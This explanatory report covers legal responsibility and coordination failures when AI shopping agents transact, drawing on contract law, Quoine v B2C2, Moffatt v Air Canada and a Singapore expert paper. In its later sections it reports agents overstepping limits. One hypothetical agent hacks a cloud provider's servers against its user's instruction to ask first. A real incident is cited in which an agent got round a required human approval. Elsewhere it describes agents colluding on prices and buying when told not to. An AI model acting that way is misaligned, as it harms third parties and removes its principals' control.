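# Accountability and coordination failures when AI agents transact with one another

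## How AI agents buy, sell and make commitments for people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as buying or negotiating, towards a goal someone has set. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An ordinary chatbot asked for a cheap shirt suggests one and waits, whereas an agent can open the shop's website, fill in the address and pay. The agent's language model chooses each action, and tools (ordinary code that searches a site, queries a database or sends a payment) carry it out.

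Both the buyer and the seller can use an AI agent. A household's agent looks for a flight, the airline's agent answers with an offer, and the two can settle the terms before any person has read them. If the result is bad, it is often unclear who has to bear the loss. There are also concerns about the companies that run the agents and the marketplaces, and about what happens when many agents act at once.

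### One purchase from instruction to dispute

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded an AI company, describes a mother who asks her agent to plan a family holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment and each merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so nothing in the case looks like fraud or a broken promise.

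A shopper's instructions to an agent are always incomplete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares them to a contract, which never covers every contingency. The shopper cannot say in advance how she would choose among all the combinations of flight, hotel and fee, so the agent guesses at what she left out. Her mandate, the recorded instructions and limits within which the agent may act, probably includes a price ceiling and some dates. Wagman observes that agent permissions today mostly cover only price, timing and product features. An instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would have stopped the flight booking.

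Next the agent searches. Some agents work through a shop's ordinary web pages as a customer would, but the shop's defences against bots can block them. Others use a protocol, a set of shared technical rules by which agents, merchants and payment firms exchange messages. The protocol gives the agent direct access to the shop's checkout, but only if the shop supports it.

The agent, or the travel site it searches, then ranks the results. The distant hotel may have come first by mistake or because someone paid for the position, and the mother cannot tell which from her booking. The difference matters for the wider market. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes leave prices roughly right if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, its effects do not average out, and prices can stop reflecting what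 people want.

If the seller also has an agent, the two agents negotiate. Language models already bargain with some skill in experiments. People have long had a strategic reason to delegate to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. They can arrange this only to a limited extent with a human negotiator, but in theory they could choose a software agent's preferences outright. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone does this, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains the parties were bargaining over.

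The agent then accepts by clicking a box or sending a message, and the airline treats the mother as its customer on terms she has never seen. If the fare is nonrefundable, acceptance is what harms her, because until then she could have withdrawn without paying anything. When payment follows, the card system checks whether she authorised the charge, which she did. Wagman writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and payment systems can verify only the authorisation to spend.

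The plane leaves on the weekend printed on the ticket, so when the mother disputes the charge, she cannot complain of a defective or missing item. Card protections may still give her some recourse, Wagman acknowledges, but they do not clearly settle who bears a loss caused by the agent's judgment.

### The parties who might answer for it

The mother could blame any of several parties. The table lists a possible role for each in the holiday. The faults in the last column are invented for illustration.

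| Party | What it does | How it might have spoiled the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model that does the planning | The model confuses two weekends |
| Tool supplier | Makes the functions an agent calls, such as a fare search | The search returns a fare without its refund conditions |
| Platform | Brings buyers and sellers together and sets the terms on which they deal | Its ranking puts the distant hotel first |
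| Provider | Supplies the finished agent to the user | The agent has no built-in stop before an irreversible purchase |
| Deployer | Puts an agent to work in its own business | The airline's agent words the offer so that the lost bags are easy to overlook |
| User | Gives the instruction | She writes "the long weekend" when there are two |
| Merchant | Sells the flight or the room | The hotel describes itself as close to the beach |
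| Third party | Has no part in the deal but feels its effects | An aunt buys her own ticket for the right weekend and finds nobody there |

Most of these roles appear in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper that records the discussions of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, convened by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The merchant has no entry of its own there, and "platform" means a place to build agents. Wagman's list has the merchant whose agent extracted worse terms and the platform that ranked the options, and also the payment firm that executed the transaction. One company often fills several rows. The airline here is both merchant and deployer, and the firm that trains a model may also sell the agent built on it. (For that reason "provider" can cover the supplier of the model as well as the supplier of the agent.)

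IMDA's group saw two difficulties in finding the responsible party. Even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear who is to blame, or in what shares. The facts may also be unavailable, because they are too costly to obtain or because the code is a trade secret. Wagman says that no rule currently decides which of the possible parties is responsible, so every failure is likely to become a dispute. Most of IMDA's group thought that contract law and the law of negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But the group also expected claimants, especially consumers, to struggle in practice, which brings its position closer to Wagman's. For example, a legal principle that would eventually assign the loss is of little help to a family if proving the claim costs more than their holiday.

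### Gaps, gatekeepers and traps

An accountability gap is a loss for which the injured party cannot, in practice, hold any person or organisation to account. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

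This can happen when the user approved a general permission weeks earlier. The agent's software presents that permission to shops as an access token, a piece of data that a website accepts as proof of authority. The token is still valid, so the retailer completes the sale. The retailer doesn't see the instruction "do not buy", which stays inside the provider's systems.

Better records would do much to close that gap, but they would leave others. The IMDA paper also discusses the case in which every party took sensible precautions and the agent still caused a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. No one may then be liable, and whether the victim should bear the loss becomes a policy question. Some members of the group replied that everyone already knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one might be taken to have accepted the risk.

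Platform control is a platform's power to decide which agents may deal on it, and on what terms. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so its customers have to shop there by hand or use whatever Amazon itself offers. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). A family that relies on an agent to book its flights would then have to book United flights themselves or choose another airline.

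A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for the parties than one they could have reached by adjusting their choices to one another's. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant in town does it, most people can't find a free table, and the restaurants fill up with bookings that users will cancel by evening.

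Lock-in occurs when any one user would lose too much by leaving a system, even if all would gain by moving together. Hadfield and Koh suggest it could arise because agents may work better with others of the same type, so an agent's value to you depends on what other people have bought. Suppose most hotels and guests in a resort use the same company's agents, which strike better deals with one another than with other companies' agents. The company then raises its fees. A family that switches alone gets worse rooms, so it stays and pays the higher fees, and other users do the same.

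### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can fail together in different ways, and the remedy depends on each agent's goals. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by those goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. It is most likely when one principal assigns several agents to a single job. Had the mother used one agent for flights and another for hotels, they could have booked different weekends, even if each choice was sensible by itself. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of failure with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models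 without the special training. With an old model and only 40 scenes, the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a road, but it shows that a pair of agents can do worse because each faithfully follows its own rules.

Conflict, in the authors' broad sense, occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. The agents need not be hostile. Suppose the checked bags are worth $120 to the family and cost the airline $40 to carry. The airline's agent offers to drop the bags and cut the fare by $30, and the family's agent accepts. Compared with the airline's first offer, the airline is $10 better off, because it saves $40 and gives up $30, and the family is $90 worse off. If the agents had kept the bags and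 raised the fare by $20, the airline would have gained $20 and the family would have lost only $20, so both would have preferred that deal. The restaurant bookings are also a conflict in this sense, because each user gains by grabbing tables but users as a group lose when they all do it.

Agents that collude coordinate successfully with each other, but at someone else's expense. If the agents of two airlines each learn that undercutting the other only starts a price war, fares stay high and passengers pay more. This can happen without the developers intending it or the agents communicating. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose after stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017.

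Better models will probably not fix miscoordination, conflict and collusion equally. The authors expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion come from the parties' interests, and more capable agents could make both worse. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) applies the same three categories to copyright, where agents might negotiate access to creative works and payment for them, and treats all three as market failures that need outside supervision.

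### How much agents buy in late 2026

AI agents still buy very little, though the amount is growing fast. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). In June of that year, an executive at the payments company Adyen described the industry as barely above zero (PYMNTS, 2026, *Adyen on Agentic Commerce*).

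Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. It doesn't give agents' share of all orders, so the previous year's number may well have been very small. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Muse, an agent that Meta introduced only in September, placed 53 per cent of agent orders in the week to 29 November, followed by Grok with 19 per cent and ChatGPT with 18. That week, 80 per cent of agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15 per cent in early September, so most of this trade now bypasses the protocols designed for it.

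Visits by agents should be counted separately from purchases. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security firm Cheq recorded a hundredfold increase in traffic from agents, but an agent that compares prices at 50 shops makes 50 visits and may buy nothing.

None of these figures separates purchases that a person approves individually from those an agent makes under a standing instruction, although that breakdown would be the most useful one for questions of responsibility. Several consumer products keep a person involved in purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's new payment service, requires a security check for every purchase, though Constantin reports that the company expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Walmart announced in October that customers would be able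 to set spending limits for agents and require approval before a purchase goes through, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*. Wagman considers an agent that needs approval for each purchase only "a faster checkout button", and therefore thinks this kind of approval will not and should not last.

A mother who has to approve each booking sees the items and the total before she pays. She has a fair chance of noticing the wrong weekend, though she could easily miss the bags. If she has given the agent a standing instruction, she finds out from the confirmation email, when the fare can no longer be refunded. Companies face the same problem with more orders. IMDA's group discussed a firm whose agents buy goods all week while its staff review the purchases only at the end. The group suggested that such a firm could write into its contracts a right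 to reverse any purchase within a week.

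## The view that whoever uses an agent is bound by what it agrees

The law usually starts from the rule that an agent's deal binds the person who put the agent to work. A firm that wants the right to reverse its agent's purchases therefore normally has to bargain for it.

The first argument for this rule is that the counterparty can't check whether an agent understood its user. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent can see the dates, the price and a valid card, but not what the guest typed into her phone. If she could withdraw whenever her agent misjudged what she wanted, she could keep the bookings that turned out well and cancel the rest by claiming they were mistakes. The hotel would have to charge its guests for this right to cancel or stop dealing with agents.

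The guest also chose to delegate, picked the agent, wrote the instruction and keeps the savings when the agent finds a bargain, so it seems fair that she should bear its bad purchases too. Only she knew what she wanted, so she was better placed than the hotel to prevent a misunderstanding. But the company that built the agent might have prevented the error more easily than either of them, and she can owe the hotel and still have a claim against that company.

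Supporters add that the rule needs no new law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Its draft legal statement started from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so people and companies must be held responsible under ordinary principles (HSF Kramer, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

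### How a contract forms when nobody reviews it

Whether a contract exists depends mainly on what the parties outwardly did and much less on what they were privately thinking. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning applied this to a car park's ticket machine. The owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in. The owner does not need to know about the transaction when it happens.

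In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). UETA's definition of an "electronic agent" covers any program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. The drafters give the example of a car maker whose computer sends an order for parts and a supplier whose computer confirms it. Under section 14, the two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or what terms resulted. A contract normally requires an intention to make one, and according to the official comment, that intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine".

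UETA's drafters bound the user because they reasoned that a tool has no will of its own. They foresaw that software might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to read the definition accordingly. UETA also has a narrow purpose. It removes the objection that a contract is invalid merely because it is electronic, and leaves most other questions, including mistake, to existing law.

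The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower still. As printed in the U.S. Code (2011), it bars anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that the agents' action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A buyer therefore can't escape a contract merely because a machine made it, but other law determines whether the machine's act was legally hers.

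UETA's rule on errors covers less than one might expect. One part applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose a buyer orders 100 widgets and her system changes the number to 1,000. She can avoid the mistaken order if the two sides had agreed to confirm every order, only the seller failed to do so, and confirming would have caught the error.

Another part protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a shopper might type 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series for companies that build shopping agents, read this provision as letting users reverse their own agents' mistakes. That reading seems too broad, because the official comment, which Proskauer quotes,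 describes an individual who errs when dealing with the other party's agent. A user whose own agent mistakenly ordered 1,000 widgets made no such error, and if the seller also used a program, no individual took part in the exchange. The user would have to rely on the contract or the general law of mistake.

The United Nations' trade law commission drafted its Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI specifically in mind and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible for an automated system's action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled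 its settings and who benefited. The Model Law leaves open any claim the user may have against a company that supplies the system as a service.

Article 8 is optional and softens the rule. A counterparty can't rely on an automated action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. A seller with no reason for suspicion can therefore still enforce the deal. The relief can also remove a single unexpected term and leave the rest of the contract in force. Some people involved in the drafting thought the article unnecessary and even undesirable, because it might interfere with national contract law. Parties can opt out of it, and businesses may soon have standard wording for such matters. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell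 and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of such wording.

### What the law of agency would add

The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else and can owe duties and pay damages. Software can do neither, so the user of an "electronic agent" is responsible for what it does, as they would be for a tool.

The difference matters because a human agent can bind the principal only within limits. Actual authority is the power the principal gave the agent, in words or by implication. In an example from Stern and Greenwood, a bar manager in charge of the menu has implied authority to order mocktail supplies for January. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has power to make the deal. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a manager who tells a distributor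 that she is authorised to buy. Her own claim is not normally enough, but the principal's decision to give her the title of manager can support the distributor's belief. A principal can also ratify a deal by adopting it afterwards. Without authority or ratification, the principal owes nothing, and the outsider can usually claim against the person who overstated her powers.

In Proskauer's example, a user asks an agent for running shoes under $100 and it buys a pair for £250. The agent had no actual authority to spend that much. The shop could still argue apparent authority, because the user connected her card to the agent and told it to buy, and the shop could not see the limit. That argument would fail if the agent had shown the shop a mandate with a $100 ceiling. Under the tool approach, the purchase is the user's act in both cases, and the visible ceiling matters only as evidence that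 the shop knew something was wrong.

Borrowing from agency law would therefore let users enforce a spending limit against any seller who can see it. An agent's unsupported message that "my user has approved a higher price" would not bind the user either, which matters because language models sometimes produce false statements. But the seller would lose the remedy it has against a human agent, since it can't sue software. IMDA's group looked at agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence.

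The provider is a company, so it could be a legal agent even though its software can't. Stern and Greenwood think a court might treat it as one if it operates the shopping agent for its customer. It would then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in her interests and avoid conflicts with its own. Some providers already declare such a relationship in their terms, while others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because the duty is demanding. At an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed on the related theory that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, was itself acting as the employers' agent.

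### Quoine v B2C2

The most thorough court decision on a bad deal between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, meaning that Quoine's own program constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program to trade on the exchange.

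On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its market-making program. The program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped posting new orders, so the exchange's list of open orders shrank. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on that list. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that the list might be empty and had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it could keep running. The market rate at the time of the trades was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether.

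Two other customers were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. Because so few orders were left to value their positions against, the exchange's software calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

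Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. In Singapore, actual knowledge makes the contract void, as though it had never existed. If the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, a court may set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules based on fairness.

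Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held that each contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, although no person knew of it. In their view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a mistake about a term, because the programs had worked out the price as their makers intended.

The majority then asked whether, if the mistake counted, B2C2 would have known of it. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of this. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he could not have predicted these trades without foreseeing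 "a perfect storm of events".

Academic critics had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have had that type of mistake in mind. They also took into account anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trade. A firm that notices the other side's error and lets its program carry on can therefore lose the benefit of the deal.

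Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" was good evidence of the answer. Mance did not think that people who trade by computer accept the risk of contracts that anyone would immediately recognise as the result of a fundamental error. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades under equity, which lets a court refuse that remedy if, for example, B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

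The majority found it artificial to imagine a human reviewing trades that both sides had agreed to make without human review. That is fair for a fast-moving exchange, but it leaves the mistaken party with a test it can hardly ever meet, because few programmers write code with other people's mistakes in mind, and those who do are unlikely to admit it.

### When no programmer foresaw the choice

An agent built on a language model is generally not deterministic, and IMDA regards it as an open question whether *Quoine* applies to such an agent. It can also be hard to identify the programmer. A shop's sales agent may depend on a developer who trained the model, a provider who wrote the software around it and a shopkeeper who typed a few lines of instructions. The shopkeeper is the most natural choice, because the majority also considered what the person running the program knew. If the agent follows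 her instructions, a court can treat its conduct as carrying out her intention. If it does something she never thought of, she may have had no relevant knowledge.

This could reward ignorance. Boonen had to choose a fallback price and explain it in court. A shopkeeper who tells her agent to "maximise revenue" has chosen nothing so specific, and the agent might start accepting obviously mistaken orders without anyone having planned it. IMDA's group worried that a firm in control of an agent could disclaim responsibility by saying that the agent behaved unexpectedly. The agent's written reasoning might not settle what happened, because it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

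Mance's approach doesn't require finding a programmer, but it helps only when the mistake is visible. The table applies both approaches, and article 8 of the Model Law, to four purchases. The dog food and New York hotel examples come from Proskauer, the Paris trip comes from Stern and Greenwood, and the last example is invented. No court has decided any of these cases, so the table shows the outcome each test would probably produce.

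| What happens | *Quoine* majority | *Quoine* dissent | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, an agent orders 101 two-packs | Binding, unless someone at the shop noticed in time or planned to exploit such errors | The buyer can undo it if any reasonable seller would have seen a fundamental error | The shop can't rely on the order if it should have known that the buyer did not expect it |
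| Asked for a room near a conference in lower Manhattan, an agent books one in Queens | Binding | Binding | Binding, because the hotel had no reason for suspicion |
| An agent books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note that the guest is attending a conference in Paris, Texas | Binding, unless a person at the hotel saw the note in time | The guest can probably undo it | Depends on whether the hotel should have known what its system received |
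| A seller sets its agent to confirm orders that only a mistaken buyer would place | The buyer can undo it | The buyer can undo it | The seller can't rely on the order |

The Queens booking is probably the most common kind of error, and no approach in the table helps with it, because to the hotel it looks like any other reservation. The same is true of the holiday flights booked for the wrong weekend.

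IMDA's group also warned that traders would be less certain of their deals under Mance's approach if each one depended on what a court later found commercially reasonable. That uncertainty seems small when the price is 250 times the market rate, but larger when an agent has paid 30 per cent too much for a sofa. Also, if agents resell goods within seconds, an innocent buyer may own them before any person notices the error, and a court applying Mance's approach could then refuse relief.

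### An airline's chatbot and the missing rulings

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is an early case about a firm's own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this after the journey, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

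Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The case supports the view that a deployer must answer for its system, and here the rule worked in the consumer's favour. But it is a limited precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the UK taskforce similarly concluded that a business can't avoid responsibility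 simply because a chatbot produced the false information.

Rulings on agents that make contracts for their users are harder to find. In mid-2026, Solicitors Journal reported no known case directly on point, which it attributed to the newness of the technology and the slowness of litigation. It found that courts in older cases tended to focus on the people and companies behind the software. In *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), for instance, an English dispute about an AI-run investment strategy, the claims were against companies, not the system. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the best-known lawsuit about shopping agents, concerns access to Amazon's site, not whether a purchase binds the user.

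### Deals the principal never wanted

Under this rule, a principal can be bound by terms that it never wanted and could not have foreseen. That was less of a worry in 1999, when a car maker's ordering system did what the car maker had set it up to do. UETA's comment finds the intention to contract in the machine's "programming and use", but Proskauer points out that these may now reflect different parties' intentions. A provider could build an agent to prefer a partner shop even when another shop offers the user a better deal. The user would then be bound by the contract even though the programming reflected the provider's intention. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that the commission's older texts assumed that the parties ran their own systems, whereas today's parties often use a third party's system over which they have little control.

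Small print raises a similar difficulty. In *Quoine*, the exchange also tried to rely on a clause, posted on its website, that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices. The court held that the clause was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice of it. An agent can read every page of a website in seconds, so a seller might argue that a buyer who uses one has had notice of every term, including those no human customer would have found.

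The usual reply, which some members of IMDA's group gave, is that the principal accepted a known risk of surprise. The group also noted that an agent's autonomy can result from someone's choice to give it a web browser and let it act. This argument fits a principle in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. Under the Restatement, a mistaken party gets no relief if she bears the risk of the mistake, and she bears it if she knew her knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. Someone who hands her card to an agent she doesn't fully understand comes close to that description.

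Stern and Greenwood ask whether this goes too far, and whether users should bear the risk simply because agents are well known for not following instructions. If knowing that agents are generally unpredictable were enough, article 8 of the Model Law would be almost useless. UNCITRAL aimed it mainly at AI systems, which are distinguished by their unpredictability, so their users could never claim to be surprised. Even the *Quoine* majority described the traders as accepting what their programs did at least within "their programmed parameters", and a language model has few such parameters.

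The reply is convincing for ordinary misjudgments. A user who delegates a hotel booking should expect an occasional bad hotel, and it would be unfair to make an innocent hotel bear the loss. The reply is much weaker for an extreme result that the seller could easily have recognised as an error, because undoing the contract would then deprive the seller only of a windfall. It is also weaker for a consumer than for a business that can test its agent and negotiate a right to cancel.

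In principle, a user who has to pay the seller can try to recover the money from the provider. But Proskauer found that developers of early agent products generally used terms that disclaimed responsibility for what the product did, and asked users to cover claims arising from its use.

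## The view that companies supplying agents should bear more of the losses

Terms like these leave users with losses that the provider may have been better able to prevent. Critics want providers to pay for more of the losses their agents' mistakes cause, even when users are still bound by the purchases.

The provider chooses the model, decides when the agent must stop and ask the user, and tests it before release. It also sees how the agent fails across all its users. One family with tickets for the wrong weekend may blame its own wording, but a provider that receives thousands of similar complaints can find the fault and fix it for everyone. The provider can insure against the remaining errors or raise its price slightly to cover them, so that no single family loses a year's holiday money.

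A user who sues may have to show what went wrong inside a model she can't examine. IMDA's group noted that even an expert who can read the code may not find the answer, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data. Nobody can say definitively how many examples a model needs, or how varied they must be. Some members concluded that a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify the error. Others replied that difficult evidence is not new and that courts would adapt.

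### Negligence and strict liability

What a user must prove depends on the kind of liability. In negligence, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than the law required, and that this breach caused her loss. She must also show that a reasonable person could have foreseen that type of loss. If the holiday agent's provider knew from its own tests that the agent confused dates and released it anyway, the mother would have good evidence of a breach, provided she could obtain the test results.

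Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that the payer was careless. The claimant must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, and often that the product was defective. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay though he had not been negligent. Some of IMDA's group saw a useful parallel between this case and an agent's unexpected behaviour. Others hesitated to class agents among the "dangerous things" covered by that rule.

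A negligence claim can succeed even if the company could not have foreseen how the harm would come about, because generally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. However, the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the way it came about.

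### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's group applied both kinds of liability to a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. She keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with Company Z, a cloud provider. Whenever she gives the agent a task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

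One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't open the document, so it hacks into Z's servers. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The hack also exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it regarded the hack as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

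The group also heard about a real incident that makes this case more plausible. An agent had repaired a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the repair. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval.

Z and the people whose documents leaked have no contract with Y, so they would probably have to sue it in negligence. They would first need to show that Y owed them a duty of care. Y could foresee that carelessness might hurt others, but the law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. A duty to everyone whose computer the agent might enter would almost be a duty to the whole world. But companies like Y intend their products to be used at scale, and people expect them to keep fixing security flaws, so they arguably ought to have strangers in mind.

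If a duty exists, a court would ask what each party could have done with what it controlled. The table summarizes the group's discussion.

| Party | Care it might have taken | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where it falls short | It can't anticipate every use of the model |
| Tool supplier | Block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked correctly |
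| Company Y | Test whether the agent obeys instructions, and build in human approval | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch it work | She did tell it, and constant watching would be a heavy burden |
| Z | Secure its servers, perhaps with barriers against agents | It had taken the industry's standard precautions |

Causation is just as hard to establish. The agent's reasoning suggests that it noticed Alice's instruction and disregarded it. If so, better wording from her would have changed nothing. But the written reasoning may be unreliable evidence, and the hack could have resulted from a combination of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt. Y could also argue that nobody would foresee a hack of this kind from an assistant that books restaurants. The group thinks the known unpredictability of agents would probably not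 settle whether the hack was foreseeable unless someone could define the type of harm to expect.

Everybody may therefore have taken reasonable care, leaving Z to bear its own loss. Under strict liability, Z would not have to prove carelessness. The group discussed letting a victim claim from any one of several companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, which would then divide the bill according to how much each controlled. That division could take a long time, so the law might name one company to pay first and recover from the others later.

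### Where the Singapore group agreed and split

The group generally thought that a company falls short of reasonable care if it neglects safeguards within its own control. It also thought that developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer, and it feared that consumers would bear most of the risk if contracts alone determined who bore the losses. Singapore already limits some disclaimers by statute. The law firm Hogan Lovells, commenting on the paper, expects that broad ones may not hold up if challenged.

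Members disagreed about how much to demand of model developers. Some wanted developers to guard only against general risks, such as false statements and data leaks, and deployers to handle the dangers of a particular use. Others argued that developers should do more because they have the most control over the model.

They also split over strict liability. Supporters liked that victims wouldn't have to argue at length about which company was at fault. Opponents feared open-ended exposure that could keep firms out of some markets. One intrusion into a cloud company can harm thousands of strangers, far more people than a house fire caused by a defective kettle. The paper mentions several compromises, including a cap on the amount, a restriction to high-risk uses or consumer sales, and a cut-off based on the number of steps between the agent and the victim. In Alice's case, a one-step cut-off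 might cover Z, and a two-step cut-off might also cover the people whose documents leaked. Any such limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves victims beyond it without compensation.

The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as academics and lawyers in private practice. None of the members spoke for their institutions. The group recommends no policy in its paper and leaves insurance for later study, although the case for making providers pay depends partly on whether they can buy insurance.

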